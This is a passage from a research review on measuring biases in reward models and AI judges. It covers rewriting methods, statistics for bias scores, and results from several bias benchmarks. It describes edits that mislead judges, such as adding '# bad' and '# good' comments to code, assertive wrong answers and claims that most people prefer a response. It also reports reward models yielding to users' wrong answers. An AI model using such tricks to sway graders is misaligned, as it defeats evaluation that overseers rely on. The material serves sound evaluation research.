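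Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes follow the same pattern in both directions. If it fixes typos in every rewrite, for example, both versions have clean spelling and the effect of fixing them cancels out. The second is that the score is the sum of separate contributions from the unwanted changes and the rest of the response. This assumption would fail if, for example, typos lowered the score more in a confident answer than in a cautious one.

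They checked the method in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the experiment with vowels and typos, a single rewrite gave a false penalty for vowels, as the plain comparison had, and only the double rewrite stayed near zero. Another test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on a review's length. They selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly linked, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. A plain comparison of long and short reviews gave badly misleading estimates. The single rewrite gave estimates near zero that drifted downward as the link strengthened, while the double rewrite's estimates stayed steady.

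Length is harder to control in real answers, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens a response and drop them when it shortens one. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel out. In one published example, the reward model ArmoRM scored a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives at 0.134. A longer rewrite, which tidied the formatting and explained the points, scored 0.174, and a version shortened again from that rewrite scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.04 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but only about 0.01 when it is compared with the shortened rewrite.

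Some of that difference is the correction working as intended, since both rewrites have tidier formatting. But the shortened version still explains points that the original only listed, so the second rewrite may not have undone all of the lengthening. A smaller change in length would also produce a smaller difference in score, which is a reason for some caution about Reber and colleagues' suggestion that length bias is mainly a product of naive evaluation.

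Other designs also compare one rewritten text with another. To measure verbosity, *BiasReducer* (2026) takes the score of a rewrite that changes it and subtracts the score of a matched control rewrite. Li and colleagues rewrote each scientific paper twice, once to make its contributions more prominent and once to make them less prominent. AI reviewers raised their overall score by an average of 0.19 for the first version and 0.05 for the second. Part of the first gain therefore probably came from the rewriting itself, so the difference between the two versions, about 0.14, is a better estimate of the effect of prominence.

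### Checking the pairs

Researchers need to check the pairs no matter how they make them, preferably before any reward model scores them, so that nobody can drop the pairs that gave unwelcome results.

The first check is that the feature changed. Checking for a confident tone, unlike checking for a fixed phrase, requires readers who don't know which version is which. Some features also make no sense for some responses. For example, Reber and colleagues had a neutral question about folding clothes rewritten with negative sentiment, and the new version asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". They used only datasets where the feature was consistently well defined.

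For matched-quality pairs, the researcher must also confirm that the two responses are equally good. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who built their pairs with RATE, collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority. An even split would suggest that neither version is better overall, but with 100 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the test could miss a modest difference. Their annotators tended to prefer responses with lists, as the reward models did, so those pairs are not matched in quality, and a reward model's preference for the list version is not by itself evidence of bias. For conflict pairs, reviewers should confirm that one answer is clearly better and that the edit hasn't changed which one.

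Researchers also need to compare the two sides on length and other measurable features. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports the average number of tokens and hedging words on each side of its training pairs, and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has more. A share near 50% indicates balance. One set, meant as a control, paired a politer response with a sounder one and failed this check. The politer responses were 29% longer and had 37% more hedging words, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the sounder ones did. A reward model's preference on those pairs could reflect any of these differences.

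Even a balanced pair can mislead if the model reacts to almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It also changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased one sentence, so the first result alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words. When they applied this standard to an earlier study of medical decisions, they found a significant effect in only 5 of 120 tests. They still found a clear gender bias with it when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

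An average difference in reward scores is less vulnerable to this problem than a count of changed answers, because random increases and decreases tend to cancel out. A harmless paraphrase is still a useful control, because rewriting may consistently raise scores, as it did for the film review with the typos.

Finally, a second language model should repeat the rewriting. Double rewriting isn't enough, because a rewriter's habits can depend on the direction of the change. The supposed preference for long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, described earlier, nearly vanished when other language models made the edits. Li and colleagues found a less extreme version of the problem with two rewriters, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Under their standard review instructions, putting more emphasis on a paper's favorable comparisons raised its average score by 0.08 when GPT-5.5 rewrote it and by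 0.32 when Opus 4.8 did. With only one of those rewriters, the researchers couldn't have told how much of the effect came from the way it carried out the instruction.

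## How do a model's choices on the pairs become a bias score?

For each controlled pair, a reward model gives one reward to the version with the feature and another to the version without it. To turn a few hundred such results into a bias score, researchers have to decide whether to count the model's choices or measure its reward differences, and how an unbiased model would behave on the same pairs.

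### Four bias scores

Let d be the reward of the version with the feature minus the reward of the version without it, and let N be the number of pairs.

| Bias score | Formula | Pairs it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | (number of pairs with d > 0) / N | Matched-quality pairs |
| Standardised difference | (mean of d) / (a standard deviation) | Matched-quality pairs |
| Accuracy drop | accuracy on plain pairs − accuracy once the wrong answer has the feature | Conflict pairs |
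| Human gap | model's win rate − human win rate on the same pairs | Any pairs, especially if their quality may differ |

The win rate is the easiest score to interpret, because an unbiased model's should be near 50% on matched-quality pairs. But it ignores the size of the reward differences. If a feature adds 0.1 to the reward in 90 pairs and subtracts 3 in the other 10, the win rate is 90% and the mean difference is −0.21. A generative judge that only names a winner produces no reward difference, so researchers have to use its win rate.

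*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports both average rewards and a win rate for one keyword, "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the word and one without, keeping the content similar. The reward model gave the answers with the word an average of 5.84 and those without it 5.23, and it scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of the pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.61 corresponds to a probability of only about 65% that an annotator would prefer the answer with the word. The win rate is higher than this probability because a small but consistent advantage counts as a full win in each pair.

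Measuring the accuracy drop requires two runs, one on plain pairs and one on the same pairs with the feature added to the wrong answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses a related score, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, which is the share of originally correct judgments that become incorrect. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 plain pairs right, and adding the feature turns 12 right choices wrong and 4 wrong choices right. Accuracy drops by 8 points, from 80% to 72%, while the Bias Sensitivity Rate is 12/80, or 15%. The rate doesn't count the 4 choices that became right, so random reactions to the edit also raise it.

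### Why raw reward differences can't be compared between models

Subtracting one reward from another removes any constant that a model adds to all its rewards, but it doesn't put two models on the same scale. In theory, the Bradley-Terry formula does that because it assumes a logistic distribution with a scale of exactly 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows. A reward difference of 1 should then mean a 73% chance of preferring the higher-reward response in every model. In practice, developers need an extra calibration step before they can treat rewards as reliable probabilities, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

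The RATE examples described earlier show how much reward scales can differ. One rewrite changed ArmoRM's reward by 0.04, and another changed FsfairX's reward by 2. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by 10 would make each d ten times as large without changing any pairwise choice or best-of-N winner, so these figures don't show that FsfairX was fifty times as sensitive to rewriting.

Dividing the average reward difference by a standard deviation from the same model cancels any constant factor that scales the model's rewards. Reber and colleagues report their effects in this form, known as Cohen's d. The result depends on which standard deviation is used. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to the reward on average, the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model's rewards for all responses have a standard deviation of 2.5. Dividing by the standard deviation of the differences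 gives 1.0, which reflects how consistent the effect is. If we divide by the standard deviation of the rewards instead, we get 0.2, which reflects the size of the effect relative to the overall variation in the model's rewards. A test set with many terrible responses would increase that variation and lower the 0.2, even though the model hadn't changed.

### What 128 wins out of 200 can show

Suppose the version with the feature wins 128 of 200 matched-quality pairs, a win rate of 64%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error for a proportion p:

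SE = √(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.64 × 0.36/200) ≈ 0.034.

The approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE, or 57% to 71%. It excludes 50%, so the model very probably prefers the feature on pairs like these.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that intervals from this formula are usually far too narrow when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if the feature wins 20 pairs out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100%. For 128 wins out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 70%, which is nearly the same as this formula gives.

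The number of prompts matters much more. The calculation above treats the 200 pairs as independent, which is reasonable if they come from 200 prompts. If they come from 40 prompts with five pairs each, the pairs for one prompt will tend to agree, because they share a topic and often much of their wording. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for this agreement. With equal groups of five, it multiplies the ordinary standard error by about √(1 + 4ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results for the same prompt:

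| Correlation within a prompt | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% to 71% |
| 0.5 | 52% to 76% |
| Close to 1 | 49% to 79% |

In the last case the 200 pairs hold little more information than 40, and the data no longer rule out an unbiased model. Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points on mathematics questions translated into several languages, and tripled it on a reading test. Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling the data many times, provided they resample whole prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for questions that appear in several paraphrases.

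Suppose that human annotators choose the version with the feature in 60% of the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a model's win rate should be close to the human rate, and here the gap between the two is only 4 points. If the 60% were exact, the interval for the gap would run from −3 to +11 points, and sampling error in the human rate would make it wider. The 128 wins are therefore good evidence that the model prefers the feature, but almost no evidence that it does so more than people do. Whether a small gap is acceptable depends on the feature. People may like flattery too, for example, and a model that matched their rate exactly would still reward it.

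Equal win rates can also hide disagreement about individual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority choose differently. In this example, the model picks the feature 128 times and the annotators 120 times. They could disagree on as few as 8 pairs (4%) or as many as 152 (76%), and the human gap would be 4 points either way. A weakness of the miscalibration rate is that it treats a two-to-one split among annotators the same as a unanimous choice.

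To rank models, researchers have to compare their scores. If a second model has a win rate of 56% on the same 200 pairs, combining the two separate standard errors gives a difference of 8 points, plus or minus about 10. Miller recommends subtracting the two models' results pair by pair, because some pairs lead both models to prefer the response with the feature, and that shared variation cancels out. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 7 points and the difference becomes statistically significant. This requires no new data, since both models have already scored the same pairs.

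### Testing many biases at once

Applying 10 tests to 26 reward models produces 260 results, and chance alone would make about 13 of them significant at the 5% level. Corrections for multiple comparisons address this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two such corrections and applies them to every comparison, including those a researcher might not report. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

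The Benjamini-Hochberg method starts with each test's p-value, which is the probability of an effect at least as large as the observed one if the feature made no difference. It sorts the p-values of L tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/L, and counts the k tests with the smallest p-values as significant.

Suppose a researcher tests one model with five changes to the responses and five changes to the prompt. The response tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, and the prompt tests give 0.04, 0.15, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. Without a correction, five results are significant. With the Benjamini-Hochberg method, only the three smallest p-values remain significant. The third, 0.012, is below its cutoff of 0.015, but the fourth, 0.03, is above its cutoff of 0.020, and the larger ones are also above theirs.

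### Reward Auditor

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, build these statistics into a complete procedure. They ask whether a reward model becomes less sure of its correct choices when the text changes in realistic ways:

1. For each preference pair, they compute the model's confidence in the chosen response, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that it is preferred.
2. They alter the pair and compute the confidence again. Five perturbations affect the prompt: quotation marks for emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, greater length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with length and formatting.
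3. They subtract the new confidence from the old one in every pair. The effect size is the mean of these drops divided by their standard deviation, and the test statistic t is the effect size times √N.
4. They run a paired permutation test. If a perturbation made no difference, a rise in confidence would be as likely as an equal drop, so a program flips the sign of each drop at random, recalculates t and repeats this B times. If c of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). With 999 shuffles, of which 9 are that large, it is 0.01.
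5. They correct the p-values for the number of perturbations.
6. They call the model unsuitable under a perturbation if the result is significant and the effect size also exceeds a preset tolerance.

The correction in step 5 is a "group-aware" version of the Benjamini-Hochberg method. It divides each test's cutoff by w, an estimate of the probability that the perturbation has no effect, so the cutoff is looser for tests in a group with many real effects. In the invented example above, suppose w is 0.4 for changes to the responses and 0.9 for changes to the prompt. At k = 4, the cutoff is 0.05 for response tests and about 0.022 for prompt tests. Exactly four results pass, so the procedure now accepts the response test with a p-value of 0.03.

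This extra sensitivity comes with only a weak guarantee against false discoveries. Zang and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most the 5% target plus several other terms. With ten tests, one of those terms is at least 34 percentage points, even under the most favorable assumptions. The true rate may well be much lower, but the proof doesn't show that.

The audit covered 26 reward models on RM-Bench. On chat questions, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 models and synonyms did so for 20, while odd spacing in the prompt affected only 3. According to the paper's text, 21 of the 26 models failed on both prompt and response changes, but by the significance marks in its results table, 15 failed on both and 22 on at least one. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

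The significance marks are a poor basis for comparing models. Qwen3-8B has a significant result for synonyms with an effect size of 0.109, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 has a nonsignificant result for formatted translation with an effect size of 0.192. With equal numbers of pairs, the larger effect would normally have the smaller p-value. A correction that sets different cutoffs for different models could explain why only the smaller effect is significant.

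*Reward Auditor* perturbs both responses in a pair, so it also does not measure a model's preference for a feature. If a model adds 1 point to any response in Markdown, putting both responses in Markdown raises both scores equally. The model's confidence stays the same, and the audit does not detect the bias. A matched-quality pair with only one response in Markdown would reveal it.

The confidence also depends on the model's reward scale. If a perturbation shrinks the gap between the two responses from 1.2 to 0.8, confidence falls from 0.77 to 0.69. In a model with the same preferences but rewards five times as large, the gap shrinks from 6 to 4 and confidence falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. Dividing by the standard deviation of the drops removes only some of this difference, because the sigmoid is curved.

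Some of the perturbations change quality as well as style. In the published example of added length, the original response correctly works out that if a month begins on a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday. The longer version wrongly concludes that it is a Wednesday, so a reward model's confidence in that answer should fall.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether their results predict the outcome of training. They took five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train two policies from the same starting model, one on ordinary text and one on perturbed text. GPT-4o compared the two policies' answers. The higher a reward model's risk score, the less often the policy trained on perturbed text won (rank correlation −0.881). The change in the reward model's accuracy under perturbation predicted the win rate much less well (correlation −0.261, not significant).

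Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easier to get. If all five high-risk models did worse than all five low-risk ones, and the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average about −0.76. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the audit can order models with similar risk. The comparison with accuracy is also uneven, because Zang and colleagues chose the ten models to differ in risk, not in accuracy. The outcome compares two policies trained with the same reward model, so a reward model that produced two equally bad policies would look robust.

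### Combining several biases into one number

A ranking needs one number per model, so researchers who want to rank models by bias have to combine the scores for different hypotheses. Consider two invented models, with each score given as the win rate minus 50 percentage points:

| Hypothesis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +20 | +4 |
| Lists | −20 | +2 |
| Flattery | +3 | +18 |
| Plain average | +1 | +8 |
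| Average size, ignoring signs | 14.3 | 8.0 |

The plain average makes model A look almost unbiased, because its strong bias toward long responses cancels its strong bias against lists. Ignoring the signs reverses the ranking, but then chance deviations no longer cancel either. A completely unbiased model would average about 3 points with 200 independent pairs per hypothesis and about 6 points with 40, so unsigned scores are comparable only between models tested on the same pairs.

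The weights can reverse the ranking again. The averages above count every hypothesis equally, but *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* weights each bias by the size of its test set. If the battery had 100 pairs for length, 100 for lists and 400 for flattery, the weighted average size would be 8.7 for model A and 13.0 for model B, so A would again be the less biased model. Flattery would count four times as much as length only because somebody wrote more pairs for it. Weights based on the harm each bias does would be easier to defend, but they depend on how developers mean to use the reward model.

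The same thing happens with real results. On the chat questions in *Reward Auditor*, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B appears more robust than Eurus-RM-7b when all ten effect sizes are added up (1.22 versus 1.75), but less robust when only the losses are counted (2.09 versus 1.89). The totals differ because the Skywork model became more confident when responses were longer or in Markdown, and these negative effects offset much of its loss elsewhere.

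## What have the main bias batteries found?

The main bias batteries all find that reward models overvalue some features, but their results differ on which features and sometimes on the direction of the bias. Much of the difference comes from how each battery's response pairs were constructed.

### Eighty hand-picked cases

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, started from judges' mistakes. They ran six generative judges on existing benchmarks, read the cases that the judges got wrong and guessed what had misled them. Then they gathered or wrote more cases of the same kind, and kept a guess only if most of the judges did worse on them. Six biases survived:

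- **Length:** the worse response is longer.
- **Concreteness:** the worse response has citations, numbers or technical terms.
- **Empty reference:** the prompt asks for, say, a summary but supplies no text, and the worse response summarizes an imaginary one.
- **Content continuation:** the worse response continues the text in the prompt instead of following the instruction about it.
- **Nested instruction:** the worse response answers a question inside that text.
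- **Familiar knowledge:** the worse response states something commonplace that doesn't fit the prompt.

The resulting battery, EvalBiasBench, has 80 conflict pairs, which the researchers edited until they all agreed on the better response. Except in the pairs testing length bias, they kept the longer response less than twice the length of the shorter one, because one of their judges had become less accurate beyond that ratio.

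Four existing reward models chose correctly in 54% to 75% of the cases. None reached 50% on length. Most of the generative judges did worse overall, though GPT-4o reached 87%.

These scores show that the faults exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers looked for cases that judges got wrong. The battery also has no plain version of each pair, so a wrong choice may come from ignorance rather than bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* makes this objection to the familiar knowledge cases. In one case, the judge compares two explanations of what someone means by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The worse explanation is that the speaker was trying to start a conversation, as if they had broken the ice. A judge that prefers it may have misunderstood the sentence.

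Park and colleagues also built a training set, OffsetBias, of 8,504 preference pairs in which the worse response looks good but contains a serious error. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but had trouble getting answers that were difficult enough. Asking for a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a missing part, worked better. For other pairs, GPT-4 answered a slightly different question while a weaker model answered the original one.

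They used the data to retrain the reward model FsfairX, then merged the retrained version with the original. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of cases:

| Bias | Cases | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | 7 | 14 |
| Concreteness | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Empty reference | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Content continuation | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Nested instruction | 12 | 7 | 10 |
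| Familiar knowledge | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 80 | 57 | 62 |

The model gained seven cases on length and lost four on familiar knowledge. With so few cases, only the larger changes deserve much attention. Park and colleagues concede that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias, and they recommend using it only with other preference data. A generative judge trained with the same data improved on all six biases, from 66% to 85% overall.

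### Do people share the preference?

EvalBiasBench relied on its researchers' own judgment of which response was better. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead asked annotators to judge 100 pairs for each of five features. They tested length, list formatting and jargon with real questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion on a topic such as whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about language technology, mostly written by people. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote each one twice, following the RATE method.

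They tested four scalar reward models. This table compares the models' average choices with the annotators' and gives the effect of the fine-tuning described below. The changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Feature | Reward models choose it | Annotators choose it | Change in models' rate after fine-tuning | Change in disagreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
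| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | 89.5% | About as often | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less than annotators | About 50% | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

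The models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, more than twice as often as the annotators did, so a win rate near 50% doesn't by itself show that a model is unbiased. The models also disagreed with the annotators' majority on more than 50% of the jargon pairs, compared with the roughly 49% expected if the two had chosen independently at their own rates. The models' choices therefore gave essentially no information about which technical answers people liked.

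By win rate, a preference for lists looks like the strongest bias, but the models disagreed with annotators on only about 15% of the list pairs. Sycophancy was mainly a problem for the three generative judges in the study, which chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the biases to the training data that all four reward models shared, Skywork v0.2. When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, annotators had picked that response 54.4% of the time, a much smaller imbalance than for lists. On the controlled pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the choice was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for the annotators.

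This explanation fits lists better than length. Length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with annotators' choices on the controlled pairs, and those annotators usually chose the shorter answer. The reward models therefore don't seem to have learned to favor length just by copying the majority. Comparing them with models trained on other data would test the explanation more directly.

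For the fine-tuning, GPT-4o added a feature to the rejected response in each of 500 to 1,000 training pairs and left the chosen response unchanged. Agreement with annotators clearly improved for jargon and vagueness. For length, the models chose the longer answer less often, but their agreement with annotators barely improved. This training teaches a model to treat the feature as a sign of a worse answer, even when it isn't. GPT-4o also wrote the test pairs with the same kind of rewriting instructions, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning to detect patterns in GPT-4o's rewrites.

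The human votes used as the standard are less reliable than they appear in the table. The agreement rate published with the data counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random would score between about 71% and 75%, depending on how often they called a tie. The annotators scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so their majority vote on any single pair is mostly noise. They still leaned clearly toward shorter answers overall, so the gap in the average rates for length is meaningful.

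The vagueness pairs may test for format as well as vagueness. In the published example, the specific answer is ordinary prose and the vague one is a series of points with labels such as "Data Utilization". A reward model that favors structured answers could give the vague one a higher score because of its format. The researchers also annotated this feature themselves and knew what they were testing.

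### Moving the feature to the worse response

JudgeBiasBench, the battery in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, returns to conflict pairs but adds the plain versions that EvalBiasBench lacked. It groups 12 biases by where the misleading feature appears:

| Group | Biases | How the researchers add the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | Rewrite the worse response to add it and the better response to weaken or remove it |
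| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | Say that most people prefer the worse response, or put "wait, wait, wait" before it |
| Presentation | Position | Put the worse response first |
| Diversity | Gender, race | Put an identity statement before the better response |

For example, a correct response says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The assertive wrong response says, "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9."

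The researchers sampled 500 pairs for each bias from HelpSteer3, a large set of human preference labels, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the rewriting. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the rewritten pairs and those with identity statements, and the researchers discarded any pair on which it disagreed with the original human label. This left between 291 and 397 pairs for each of those biases. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that 95% had the intended feature and 97% kept the original order of quality.

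The battery covers 11 generative judges and 7 scalar reward models. Reward models score each response separately, so the context and presentation tests don't apply to them. The Bias Sensitivity Rate (the share of correct choices that turn wrong) reached 42.4% for Prometheus, a generative judge trained for evaluation, but only 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

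The published counts of changed choices affect how to interpret the reward models' rates. The names here are shortened. AllenAI-Instruct and AllenAI-Base are two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Reward model | Bias Sensitivity Rate | Right choices turned wrong | Wrong choices turned right | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 points |
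| Skywork-V2-Qwen | 11.4% | 270 | 200 | 2.3 points |
| Skywork-v0.2-Llama | 20.6% | 499 | 230 | 9.0 points |
| AllenAI-Instruct | 23.3% | 588 | 161 | 14.2 points |
| AllenAI-Base | 26.6% | 639 | 182 | 15.2 points |

The paper describes even Skywork-V2-Llama as highly susceptible to several biases. But overall, the edits corrected nearly as many of its choices as they spoiled, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Most of its 11.4% therefore looks like a general reaction to edited text. In contrast, the edits pushed AllenAI-Instruct toward the worse response far more often than away from it. The two models had almost the same accuracy on the plain pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), which therefore didn't predict this difference.

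Attractive formatting was the most damaging of the seven superficial features for most of the reward models, reversing 20% to 50% of their correct choices. False appeals to authority reversed only 4% to 12%.

The filter may hide some bias. If Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to a worse response because it was longer, the researchers discarded the pair as if the rewriting had changed the response's quality. The filter removed 209 of the length test's 500 pairs, some of which may have been the most revealing.

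The paper's weakest finding is that reward models are particularly vulnerable to gender and race bias. A reward model could penalize a response that starts with "I am a woman" before comparing two decimals because the statement is irrelevant, or because it is an odd thing for a chatbot to write. An equally irrelevant opening, such as "I am a morning person", would have controlled for this. Differences between the identity statements are more suggestive of bias. A third AllenAI model lost 55% of its correct choices in the race test and 33.5% in the gender test, although the two tests used different pairs.

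The researchers also trained new reward models on pairs in which the worse response had the biased feature. One of them, built on Llama-3.1-8B, lost only 9.3% of its correct choices, compared with 31.2% for a version trained on ordinary preference pairs. But its accuracy rose from 77.2% on the plain pairs to 83.7% when the worse response had the feature. An unbiased model should not do better on the misleading pairs. The rewriting may have made the better responses slightly clearer, but the model had probably also learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer.

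### Yielding to a wrong user and being helped by a right one

Besides flattery, sycophancy can mean accepting a factual answer because the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues test reward models for this using about 27,000 multiple-choice questions from four sets covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They first check whether each model gives the correct option its highest score. Then they add "I think the answer is..." to the user's message, followed by a right or wrong answer, and score the options again.

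They report separate rates for three situations. The last column gives the range over the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Knew the answer, yielded to a wrong user | Knew the answer, agreed with a right user | Got it wrong alone, helped by a right user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 28–61% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 19–69% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen | 23.7% | 95.9% | 35–57% |
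| AllenAI-Instruct | 58.3% | 99.6% | 70–96% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama | 30.8% | 89.3% | 27–50% |

A reward model that ignored the user would score 0%, 100% and 0% across a row, while one that always followed the user would score 100% in all three columns. AllenAI-Instruct is closer to always following the user. It yields to users who are wrong more than twice as often as Skywork-V2-Qwen does, but users who are right also help it much more, a trade-off that a single sycophancy score would hide.

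Some of the yielding may not be deference. Skywork-V2-Llama had answered every question in its first two columns correctly without a suggestion, yet it switched to a wrong answer 10.7% of the time when the user suggested the correct one. Deference can't explain those switches, so the extra sentence must have affected its scores in some other way. A control prompt that mentioned an answer without endorsing it would help separate the two effects.

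The same study found that all five reward models were more accurate when the correct option appeared in certain positions in the prompt. DeBERTa, the oldest, favored the last option, while the other four tended to favor the first. The effect was largest on mathematics questions and small on general knowledge for most of the newer models.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how much more likely a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in magnitude, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Unlike the other tests, this one used existing responses instead of controlled pairs, so the correlations may reflect differences in quality rather than style.

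Most of the battery uses short answers to questions with a known solution, so its results may not carry over to essays. Four of the five reward models come from two developers, and the uncertainty test uses only one hedging phrase.

### Removing a bias from inside a reward model

Fein and colleagues try to correct biases without retraining. The final layer of a scalar reward model computes the reward as w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and w and b are fixed. The dot product w·h multiplies the matching entries of w and h and adds the results.

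To correct a length bias, they collect h for many verbose answers and many concise ones. They subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p called a probe. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

The new reward is w·h′ + b, which equals (w − (w·p)p)·h + b, so the correction is equivalent to removing the probe's direction from the reward model's final layer.

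As an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, let p = (1, 0), w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0. A concise answer has h = (3, 4) and a verbose version has h = (5, 4), so their rewards are 5.5 and 6.5. Setting the first number to zero turns both into (0, 4), which has a reward of 4. If the first number had also carried information about quality, the correction would have removed that too.

The method worked well for length. Before the correction, AllenAI-Instruct preferred a correct mathematics solution to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. After the correction, the figures were 81.9% and 75.5%. The smaller gap also makes it unlikely that mistakes in the verbose rewrites explain most of the original difference. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy with concise ones,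 which suggests that it had been relying on length.

The correction for hedging was just as effective. Before it, models lost an average of 9 to 31 percentage points of accuracy when the correct answer contained the hedge. Afterward, the average loss was below 2 points for every model, and two models were slightly more accurate with the hedge.

Correcting for stated confidence helped one reward model and hurt another. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured how well the label that a model scored highest matched the answer's correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-V2-Qwen but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-Llama, apparently because the Llama model also used those directions to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Removing only half of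 the component along those directions avoided the drop.

The method failed on sycophancy. On one set of questions, it reduced how often Skywork-V2-Qwen yielded to wrong users from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced how often right users helped the model from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the mathematics questions, AllenAI-Instruct yielded even more than before. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user is too entangled with useful signals for a simple correction. A more basic obstacle may be that a reward model that can't identify the correct answer can't distinguish right users from wrong ones, so anything that makes it follow users less will also make right users less helpful to it.

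### Changes that should not affect the ranking

Unlike the other batteries, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model's accuracy stays the same when preference pairs from RewardBench are changed in ways that should not affect which response is better.

They use 28 changes in three groups. Controlled changes follow a template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and response. Naturalistic ones include paraphrases, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back. The rest target particular subjects, such as code or mathematics.

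The ten reward models, three of them generative, all ranked near the top of RewardBench. All three groups of changes reduced accuracy, often to below the 50% expected from guessing. The more adversarial changes usually reduced it the most. One such change added the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one.

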